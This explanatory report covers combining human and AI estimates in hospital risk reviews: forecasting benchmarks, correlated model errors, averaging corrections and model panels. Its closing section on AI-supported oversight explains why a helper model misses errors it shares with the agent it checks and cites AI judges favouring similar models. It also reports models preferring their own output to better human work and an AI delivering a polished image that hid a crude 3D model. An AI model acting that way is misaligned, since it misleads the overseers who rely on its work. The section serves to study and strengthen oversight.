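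The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answered different questions in 2026. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

How well AI systems forecast also depends on the kind of question. They first matched superforecasters in May, on questions that ForecastBench generates automatically from data series such as share prices. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the platform questions can also be answered mainly by looking up data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and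 so has an interest in the answer.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem with dates by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A 20-point lead means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about four-fifths of the probability the professionals gave it, while a 0.26-point lead means the two probabilities were almost equal. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

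AI did even better in Metaculus's public summer contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions with clear outcomes and deadlines. A risk manager who types a question into a chatbot is using a weaker system. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind systems like this.

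### When people forecast with an assistant

These contests compare people with AI, whereas a risk team consults a model and then makes its own estimate. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested that arrangement with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, participants forecast six numbers for the end of the year, including a share index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the dollar-rouble exchange rate.

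One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to work like a superforecaster, starting from base rates (how often similar things had happened) and splitting hard problems into parts. Another group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. When the researchers asked each assistant for its own forecasts, the overconfident one was further off on all six questions. It overestimated migrant arrivals by 471 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other assistant.

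The comparison group also had a chatbot, an older and weaker model that was told not to forecast. This kept the groups similar in how much they engaged with the task, but it means the experiment cannot show whether either assistant was better than no AI.

People using the careful assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the comparison group's, and those using the overconfident one made errors 28 per cent smaller. More skilled forecasters improved about as much as less skilled ones. The researchers suspect that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model helps even when the model's own forecasts are poor.

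One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing rate in trillions of calculations per second, distorted these averages. Many participants seem to have entered something closer to Bitcoin's price in dollars. Users of the overconfident assistant were less likely to make this mistake, and their median answer was about 100,000 times as high as the others' and much nearer the truth. The table shows the results with and without that question. Errors are in units of the comparison group's spread, and lower is better.

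| | Weak chatbot | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals' average error, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Error of the group's median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Error of the group's median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Schoenegger and colleagues predicted that a shared assistant would make forecasts more alike and so weaken the wisdom of crowds, the tendency of a group's median or average to beat most of its members. They found no consistent sign of this, because the group results reversed depending on whether the Bitcoin question was included. They tested the prediction only by measuring the accuracy of the medians and did not report how much the forecasts varied.

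With the Bitcoin question excluded, individuals with the overconfident assistant made smaller errors than the comparison group, but their median was almost twice as far from the truth. This is probably because their errors no longer cancelled out, as with the three hospitals that consulted one model. Each member of a risk team could therefore truthfully report that the model had helped, even though the team's estimate had become worse.

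The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and it rests on five questions. Having many participants does not make up for having so few questions. An assistant that is wrong about migrant arrivals is wrong for everyone who consults it, so hundreds of users provide only one test of its advice on that subject. An experiment with six participants and 991 questions would be a better test of how good the assistants were. The questions also concerned public statistics five weeks ahead, and none involved anything as unfamiliar as a new ordering agent.

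### Errors that models share with each other and with people

A team might consult a second company's model to guard against bad advice from the first. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined whether this works in three studies based on questions from Metaculus.

In the first study, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. All three models are old, and they answered without searching for news. The error on each question is the forecast minus the outcome, so a 70 per cent forecast for an event that does not happen has an error of +0.7. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors rise and fall exactly together.

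Some questions had been settled years earlier, so the models' training text may have contained the answers. Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty, and the correlation barely changed, at 0.78.

Part of the correlation would appear even if the models were not similar, because every forecaster's error is measured against the same outcome. If two people who have never met put every question at close to 50 per cent, both are about 0.5 too low when the event happens and about 0.5 too high when it does not, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same 568 questions. The true difference between models and people may be much smaller than these figures suggest.

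The direction of the errors is clearer evidence of a common fault. All three models gave too high a probability to "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Asking all of them would not have removed that lean. (How much a team gains by averaging forecasts with correlated errors is a matter of arithmetic.)

In the second study, Spiro looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. It covered 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after the following January. The community's forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' later forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the actual outcomes, no clear influence from the models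 remained.

That result is weak evidence that people are immune. The test had about 23 per cent power, so it would miss a real effect of the size Spiro measured more than three times out of four. Spiro estimates that around 500 questions would be needed. The later forecasts also came only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few people used it routinely. Metaculus forecasters are also skilled and keep track of their results. Their community forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the 568 questions, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy a model. A nurse who seldom estimates probabilities may have more reason to do so.

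In the third study, Spiro compared the errors of people and models by sorting questions into five subjects and measuring how far forecasts in each leaned towards "yes". Before ChatGPT, the human and model patterns were already closely correlated (0.87). On technology questions, people and models both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it would be expected to rise if people had absorbed the models' errors.

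Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training text. If so, a specialist who overestimates a danger may ask a model, receive the same overestimate and take it for confirmation. The idea is plausible, but the evidence covers only five subjects, and the change after ChatGPT could easily have been due to chance. The technology result before ChatGPT comes from only 16 questions. If unusually few of the events in those questions happened, people and models would both appear to have overestimated them, even if the models had not learned the bias from people.

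### Severity ratings that lean the same way

Newer models leaned in the same direction when they rated the severity of risks. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026), five models and 50 people played the role of an analyst checking a partner company's security. They read the partner's answers to 18 questions on topics such as backups, staff training and account access, then rated the risk in each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high). The models included ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

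The five models' average rating was 1.94, compared with 3.60 for people, and was below the human average on all 18 questions. One answer described a hardware inventory that covered about 98 per cent of the company's equipment. People rated the risk at 3.7, while the models' ratings ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. ChatGPT came closest to the human ratings overall, with an average of 2.92.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the scenarios were invented and had no correct ratings. The partner's answers mostly described good practice, so the models' low ratings may have been right. People may have discounted the answers because companies tend to flatter themselves in such questionnaires, while the models may not have made that adjustment. The 50 people included interns and general IT staff, and fewer than half worked in security. But senior staff and specialists gave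 higher ratings than the rest (3.87 against 3.12), so inexperience is less likely to explain why people rated the risk higher than the models did.

The models and the people agreed much better on how to rank the answers from least to most worrying, with a correlation of 0.81 between their average ratings across the 18 questions. Models may therefore be more useful for sorting risks than for deciding how serious each one is. The instructions also defined only the two ends of the scale, so one rater's 2 could mean the same as another's 4. A hospital can reduce this problem by defining every point, for example 3 as "temporary harm to one patient".

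A lean like this would affect the whole team if its members started from the model's number. Suppose the six specialists would rate a scenario at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 on their own, an average of 3.7. Before they rate it, the risk manager shows them a model's rating of 2, and each moves 40 per cent of the way towards it, about the weight people gave a personal AI's advice in the forecasting experiment described earlier. Their ratings become 1.4, 2, 2.6, 3.2, 3.8 and 5, an average of 3.0. If the hospital requires a safeguard for any scenario with an average above 3.5, it would no longer require one here.

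Averaging the six opinions does not help, because the model has lowered the average. The gap between the highest and lowest rating has also shrunk from 6 points to 3.6, so the team appears to agree more closely on the lower figure. The team has reached premature consensus without members pressuring or persuading one another. If the specialists had been overcautious, the same shift would have improved their rating, but the minutes would not show whether the model had made the rating better or worse.

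No standard correction would fix the problem, because Spiro's models gave probabilities that were too high, while these models rated risks lower than people did. Soleimani also found that the wording of a prompt could change how severe a model's scenarios were. The risk manager could measure the chosen model's bias by having it rate 20 of the hospital's past incidents, with the outcomes removed, and comparing its ratings with the harm that followed. Even so, the specialists should write down their own ratings first.

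### Questions that suit an AI estimate

AI estimates deserve the most weight where similar events have happened often, the data are available, and the outcome will be known soon enough to check the estimate. Some questions in a risk review meet these conditions, but many do not.

| Question about the ordering agent | What an estimate can draw on | Sensible use of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the supplier run out of a certain antibiotic this winter? | Shortage records and current news | A first estimate that the team can score in spring |
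| How many orders will the hospital place next month? | Its own past orders | Possibly none, if a simple statistical program does as well |
| Would fewer patients be harmed if a pharmacist approved every substitution? | Hospitals with and without such a rule, which differ in other ways | Arguments and evidence, with little weight on the number |
| Will the agent accept a product of double strength? | No record, but a test can settle it | Help with designing the test |
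| Will a nurse on this ward notice the wrong strength? | The habits of the staff | A comparison after the nurse has answered |

A language model may add nothing when forecasting a plain series of numbers, such as monthly orders. Xu and colleagues found no firm evidence that language models forecast such series more accurately than specialised programs. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model is more useful when the relevant information is in text, such as a news report of a fire at a drug factory.

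Questions about safeguards are conditional, because they ask what would happen if the hospital adopted a rule. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they were preparing a new test.

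Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the team's question. Hospitals that require a pharmacist's approval may have introduced the rule after a run of accidents. A model could then correctly predict more harm in hospitals with the rule, although the rule prevents harm. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

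People and AI both struggle to forecast new kinds of events. Alexander notes that both have underestimated progress in AI year after year. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, within the year, and it did. A hospital predicting what the next version of its ordering agent will be able to do should expect similar surprises. For rare catastrophes, such as human extinction, nobody can build a track record to test whether a model's estimates are any good.

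When a question doesn't suit a model, a team can often split it into parts, some of which do. Suppose a drug's usual strength runs out 12 times a year, and the supplier offers double strength in a quarter of those cases. The agent accepts one in ten of those offers, and the ward fails to notice a third of the wrong packages. The expected number of double doses is 12 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 = 0.1 a year, or about one every ten years. A model could estimate the number of shortages from public records. The pharmacist would have to estimate how often the supplier offers double strength, the engineer could test how often the agent accepts it, and the nurse knows most about how often the ward misses a wrong package.

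If the team had asked only for the final probability, a model's answer might have relied on an unstated assumption that the ward misses one wrong package in 30. The answer would then have been one double dose in a hundred years, and the team could not have seen where the mistake was. Harford argues that a forecasting exercise is often valuable for the thinking it requires as well as for the number it produces, much as people learn from writing an essay themselves rather than having it written for them. Here, that thinking includes asking the nurse, who could explain why one in 30 is far too optimistic for a busy ward where staff set the pumps from habit.

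## Combining estimates when everyone has consulted the same AI

Once all six specialists have an estimate, the risk manager has to combine them. The usual way is to average them, which works well when the estimates are independent. If the specialists all consulted the same model, their estimates are not independent, and the average may be no more accurate than it would have been without the model, even if the model improved every specialist's estimate.

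### Why averaging works

An average does well when its members' errors point in different directions. For squared errors there is an exact rule, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use to explain why groups of forecasters succeed:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean. In the three-hospital example, the true risk was 10 per cent and the unaided estimates were 4, 9 and 17. Their average squared error was (36 + 1 + 49) / 3 = 28.7, and their diversity was also 28.7, so the mean was exactly right. With the shared model, the estimates were 5, 6 and 7. The average squared error fell to 16.7, but diversity fell to 0.7, so the mean of 6 missed by 4 points, a squared error of 16.

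*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes the effect of a shared source as a tradeoff between individual accuracy and diversity. The source helps the group only if it reduces the members' errors more than it reduces the differences between their estimates.

A team can work out its diversity straight away, but not its errors, which depend on the outcome. Until the outcome is known, it can only reason from how its errors usually behave. Suppose each of *n* judges makes errors with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. The sum of their errors has a variance made up of *n* terms of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair of judges. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

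σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is σ²/*n*. In general, the average is as good as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Six people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 count as three independent judges. At 0.6, they count as 1.5. Three models with the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro measured count as about 1.2. With a correlation of *r*, adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/*r*, which is 5 at 0.2 and 1.7 at 0.6. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found them "remarkably low".

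The formula assumes that the judges are equally accurate and that their errors have no consistent direction. If all six specialists tend to guess ten days too low, their average will also tend to be ten days too low, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

### One model counted six times

Suppose the team is estimating how many days a failure of the ordering agent would disrupt the supply of medicines. Each specialist's error has a standard deviation of 20 days and the model's has one of 10. All the errors are independent and none leans high or low. The best weight for one specialist to give the model is then 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8. A specialist who does this has a typical error of

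√(0.2² × 400 + 0.8² × 100) = √80 = 8.9 days

So each of them has acted sensibly and more than halved a 20-day error. When the manager averages the six assisted estimates, the specialists' own errors partly cancel, but the model's error is the same in all six and does not shrink at all:

√(0.2² × 400/6 + 0.8² × 100) = √66.7 = 8.2 days

Without any AI, the average of the six estimates would have had an error of √(400/6), which is also 8.2 days. The model therefore made each member far more accurate without improving the accuracy of the team's average. The correlation formula gives the same answer. Of the 80 units of variance in each assisted estimate, 64 come from the model, so the correlation between any two is 64/80 = 0.8, and six such estimates are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

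As a group, the specialists err by comparing the model with one person rather than with the team's average. That average has a variance of 66.7 before anyone consults the model, so the best weight for the group to give the model is 66.7 / (66.7 + 100) = 0.4, which reduces the error to 6.3 days.

Whether the same habit would help depends on the team's size. With three specialists, giving the model's estimate a weight of 0.8 lowers the team's error from 11.5 to 8.3 days. With twelve, it raises the error from 5.8 to 8.1 days, because the average of twelve independent estimates is already more accurate than the model's.

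People often give advice less weight than this. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the average weight given to a personal AI's advice was 0.41, almost exactly the best group weight in the example, so a reluctance to take advice could protect the team's estimate even though it makes each person less accurate. But when 69 participants in that research received forecasts from both a company's AI and a personal one, they gave their own first forecasts a weight of only 0.35 and the two AIs a combined 0.65. If a hospital buys a second assistant, the final figure may reflect even less of its specialists' own knowledge.

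### Correcting the average afterwards

A team can undo the overcounting if it has kept the estimates its members made before consulting the AI. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds*, a working paper by Pal, Palley and Satopää from the business school INSEAD, proposes a procedure that starts from the average of the assisted estimates and moves it towards or away from the average of the earlier ones. The procedure corrects for both the repeated counting of the AI and people's tendency to give its advice too much or too little weight.

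In the hospital example, suppose the first estimates average 60 days and the model's estimate is 40. If the specialists give the model a weight of 0.8, their assisted estimates average 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44. The best combination gives the model a weight of 0.4, which yields 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52, halfway back from 44 to 60. If the specialists had distrusted the model and given it a weight of only 0.2, their assisted average would have been 56, and the manager would have had to move that average further from the first estimates to reach 52.

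Pal and his colleagues derived the procedure from a simplified mathematical model of how people combine information and tested it in three laboratory experiments. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* reports that the procedure was never less accurate than the AI-assisted crowd, the AI alone or the crowd without AI, and in many cases was more accurate. This is encouraging for a method that needs only one extra column in a spreadsheet. A risk manager who does the sum by hand, as here, still has to judge how accurate the AI and the specialists usually are.

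If nobody wrote down a first estimate, an older, related procedure may help. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) asks each person for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's. People who have private knowledge expect their colleagues to stay closer to what everyone has seen, so the gap between the two answers shows whether that knowledge raises or lowers the estimate. Rilling's formula is three times the average estimate minus twice the average guess. Suppose the assisted estimates average 44, and the specialists, knowing that everyone has seen the model's 40, guess that their colleagues will average 41. The formula gives 3 × 44 − 2 × 41 = 50, which is much closer to the best answer of 52.

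The method beat the plain average in all twelve datasets Rilling tried, which covered calories, grocery prices, coin flips, basketball and general knowledge. However, those crowds had 46 to 165 members. In a team of six, the guesses about colleagues will be noisy, and each day of error in the average guess moves the result by two days. The method is a reasonable way to check a consensus that looks suspicious, but it works poorly as a replacement for first estimates.

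### When the specialists make the same mistakes

The example so far assumes that the specialists' own errors are independent, which is too optimistic. They work in the same building, have read the same supplier's brochure and may all overlook the same public holiday. The table repeats the example with different correlations between the errors in their first estimates, while keeping the model's errors independent of theirs.

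| Correlation between specialists' errors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the team's average without AI (days) | 8.2 | 11.5 | 16.3 |
| Error if each gives the model a weight of 0.8 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Best group weight for the model | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Error at the best weight | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Best combination of 60 and 40 | 52 | 49 | 45 |

The more alike the specialists are, the more weight the model should get and the less harm they do by all relying on it. At a correlation of 0.6, the assisted average of 44 is already within two days of the best answer, so moving it to 52 would overcorrect. A team drawn from one department should therefore correct its average less than a team with a pharmacist, a nurse and an engineer who know different things.

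This holds only while the model's errors are unrelated to the specialists'. If the model learned the specialists' misconceptions from its training text, as Spiro suspects, its agreement with them is weaker evidence than the table implies, and weighting the estimates differently won't remove the error they all share.

### Panels of similar models

Consulting several models is another way to stop one model's error from dominating. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven families judged pairs of sentences, deciding for instance whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

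On the main test, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine models together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

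More complex ways of counting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap. On two further tests, the best single model did better than the whole panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 per cent of the time, so a chair who gets the same figure from several chatbots still can't be sure it is right.

Kohli's effective numbers are higher for human annotators, between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because human opinion also defined the right answers. If a sentence is ambiguous, nine models may share a defensible reading that most annotators rejected. Still, the result agrees with Spiro's on forecasts and comes from more recent models.

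Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, took the median of twelve AI models' forecasts and found it about as accurate as the crowd forecast from a tournament with roughly 900 people. But the models' average probability was well above 50 per cent, although almost as many questions resolved "no" as "yes", and combining models does not remove a bias that they share.

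### Choosing models whose errors differ

Aitchison and colleagues asked which models a forecaster should combine when there is money for only five forecasts per question. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a spring 2025 Metaculus contest for AI systems. The candidates were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting questions. All five worked from evidence collected in advance. The researchers scored all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models, with no more than three from any one.

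The best mixture combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The researchers measured each model's contribution by removing it and finding the best mixture without it. Removing Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

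Yet Grok was only third in accuracy when it forecast alone. It was valuable because its forecasts differed more from the rest. Similarly, a mixture of GPT-5 and Gemini scored at most 0.6 points more than the better of the two, while adding the specially trained model to that pair gained about 2.7 points.

The gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, give no confidence intervals. They also chose the best mixture using the same questions they scored it on, which favours mixtures that happened to do well on those questions. Newer versions of these models may resemble one another more or less than these did. The result is a reason to test candidate models together on past questions, and to prefer a slightly weaker model that makes different mistakes over a second copy of the strongest, but not a reason to buy Grok in particular.

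Atwell and Twyman found a similar pattern among people. In one experiment, 947 participants predicted American inflation, and in another, 1,198 estimated the number of sweets in a bowl. Some could choose among several decision aids, such as a piece of relevant information or a rule of thumb, while others received one at random. The crowds whose members chose their own aids were more accurate because different aids produced different errors, not because people converged on the most accurate aid. None of the aids was a language model, but the finding is a reason not to require all six specialists to use whichever assistant scored best in a trial.

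### Models that discuss their forecasts

A team could let several models read one another's reasoning instead of only averaging their forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tried this with 202 questions from the same Metaculus contest. In each group of three, the models first forecast separately. Each model then saw all three forecasts and the reasons for them, with instructions to criticise and compare them, before forecasting again. The group's answer was the median.

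Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others were three copies of one model. The three members either had the same background information or each had a different part of it. The scores are log losses, which are lower (better) when a forecast gave more probability to what happened.

| Group of three | Before discussion | After discussion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
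| Different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Identical models, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Identical models, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4 per cent through discussion, while groups of identical models did not improve. For the mixed groups, shown in the first row, the typical probability given to the real outcome rose from about 61 to 62 per cent. Only that row is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a strict correction for four comparisons. The mixed groups were also ahead before discussion, by at least as much as they gained from it, so simply averaging the estimates of different models provides most of the benefit of using them.

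The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can pool scattered facts, as the pharmacist, the engineer and the nurse need to do. The background information did not clearly improve the accuracy of even the first forecasts, so the models had little worth pooling. The discussion also lasted only one round, after each model had committed to an answer. A longer exchange would give the models more chances to drift towards the majority, as groups of AI agents have done elsewhere.

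### Entering the model once

The hospital can compare its options using the same example, in which the specialists are independent, their first estimates average 60 days, and the model's estimate is 40 days. The rows with several models are based on the assumptions that each model is as accurate as the first, that the models' estimates also average 40 days, and that their errors have Spiro's correlation of 0.77.

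| Method | Combined estimate (days) | Typical error (days) |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates only | 60 | 8.2 |
| Assisted estimates, same model for all | 44 | 8.2 |
| Assisted estimates, a different model for each specialist | 44 | 7.4 |
| First estimates, with the model as a seventh judge | 57 | 7.1 |
| Half the first estimates' average, half the model | 50 | 6.5 |
| First estimates, with one model at its best weight (0.40) | 52 | 6.3 |
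| First estimates, with three models' average at its best weight (0.44) | 51 | 6.1 |

Giving each specialist a different model helps less than keeping the specialists' first estimates and counting a single model's estimate once. After that, adding two more models cuts the error by only another 0.2 days. A hospital with a limited budget should spend it on the specialists' time before it pays for more subscriptions.

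Forecasting research supports the same conclusion. When Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, the models became 17 to 28 per cent more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The sealed method of Berger and colleagues applies the same principle to yes-or-no decisions. They suggest reserving the most skilled person for cases where the first person and the AI disagree. Keeping a human judgement separate is only worthwhile if the person has some relevant knowledge. The method fared worst on fake hotel reviews, which people alone spotted 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

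The best weight for the model depends on error sizes that a risk team seldom knows. It is right to count the model as a seventh judge if it is as accurate as one specialist, and to give it half the weight if it is as accurate as the six together. Counting it as a seventh judge is the safer default when it has no track record. In the example, this beats ignoring the model as long as the model's typical error is below about 29 days, whereas giving it half the weight leads to an error of 10.8 days if the model is no better than one specialist.

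That caution reduces accuracy when the model is far better than the people. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a contest to pick the more successful of two ventures. The best human results were correct in three out of five comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct in nearly four out of five. Adding human judgements to the AI's made the result worse, which the researchers call the "augmentation trap". If the hospital's model had a typical error of 5 days and each specialist one of 40, an equal average of all seven estimates would have a typical error of 14 days. The best weighting would give the specialists a combined weight of about 0.09 and improve on the model by only a fifth of a day. So on questions that the hospital can score, such as drug shortages, it should give the model more weight if the model's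 record supports it.

Averaging only first estimates can also lose useful information, because the model's answer may contain a fact as well as a number. If it reminds the pharmacist that a second supplier exists, the pharmacist's revised estimate is better because it accounts for that supplier, but an average of first estimates would leave out the correction. The risk manager can let specialists change a first estimate when they write down the fact that changed it. A revision that only moves closer to the model's 40 can stay out, because the calculation already includes the model's figure separately.

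## Using AI to help oversee AI systems

The hospital's ordering agent is an AI and probably runs on a language model. If the team asks another language model whether the agent is safe, the team is practising AI-supported oversight, in which people use AI to help judge an AI system's safety or conduct. It then matters whether the second model makes the same mistakes as either the agent or the specialists.

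If the agent treats two packages as the same drug because their names match, a helper that reviews the agent's orders by comparing names in the same way will find nothing wrong. The team may then mistake the helper's approval for a second opinion.

### What agreement between two models is worth

In a hypothetical trial, the agent chooses among four products for each of 100 orders, and the pharmacist later finds that it chose correctly 80 times. The helper also gets 80 of the same orders right, without seeing the agent's choices. The more often the two make the same mistake, the less the team can trust their agreement.

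| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the right product | 64 | 74 |
| Both choose the same wrong product | 1 | 12 |
| They choose different products | 35 | 14 |
| Share of agreed orders that are right | 98% | 86% |
| Agent's 20 mistakes on which the helper disagrees | 19 | 8 |

If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, an order they agree on is almost certainly right. If the models share most of their mistakes, agreement raises the team's confidence only from 80 to 86 per cent, and the helper misses 12 of the agent's 20 mistakes. This worse check also leaves the team less work, with only 14 disagreements to settle instead of 35.

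Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this overlap called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, two unrelated models would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 65.3 per cent of orders by chance. The 3 is the number of wrong products that a mistaken model could choose. The models with shared mistakes agree on 86 per cent, so their CAPA is (0.86 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.60. Unrelated models score 0, and models that agree less often than chance score below 0.

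CAPA corrects for chance agreement. Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right. CAPA also improves on an older measure that counted two different wrong answers as agreement. When a model gives a probability for every option, CAPA uses all the probabilities, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.

### AI judges favour models like themselves

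Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models acting as judges are biased towards similar models. They had 39 models answer each of 8,707 difficult questions in 14 subjects twice, once by choosing from a list and once in their own words. The multiple-choice answers showed how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key.

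All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against the Qwen model's 41.

Accuracy explains part of the correlation, since good judges resemble good models, which deserve high marks. Adjusting for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. The rest may arise because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it accepts mistakes that it would also have made.

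The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make one model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. The similarity scores also come from multiple-choice exam questions, while safety reviews have no fixed set of answers to choose from.

Current models show a related bias. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. These are one organisation's tasks, and preferring your own work is not the same as overlooking a danger. But if the risk manager asks a model to merge its own list of scenarios with the specialists',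 the model may cut the nurse's entry about infusion pumps.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that the centre built to evaluate AI work on freelance projects. The judge opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, but the centre concluded that human judges are still necessary. In one design project, anyone who looked only at the attractive picture of a room that GPT-5.5 delivered would have been fooled. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

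### Better models, more similar mistakes

Using a helper from a different company than the agent's may be becoming a less effective precaution. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. This trend was stronger among models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

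The training and tuning that make models produce similar ideas may also give them the same blind spots. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, a position paper by Rios-Sialer (2026), warns that a model that suppresses rare outputs loses the highest-stakes cases, and a safety review is largely about such cases.

More capable models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose the agent and the helper improve until each is right on 98 of 100 orders, and they share 90 per cent of their remaining mistakes. Shared mistakes fall from 12 per 100 orders to 1.8, so patients are much safer, but the helper now catches only a tenth of the agent's mistakes. The hospital would be right to trust the agent more, but because the agent makes fewer mistakes rather than because the helper checks its work.

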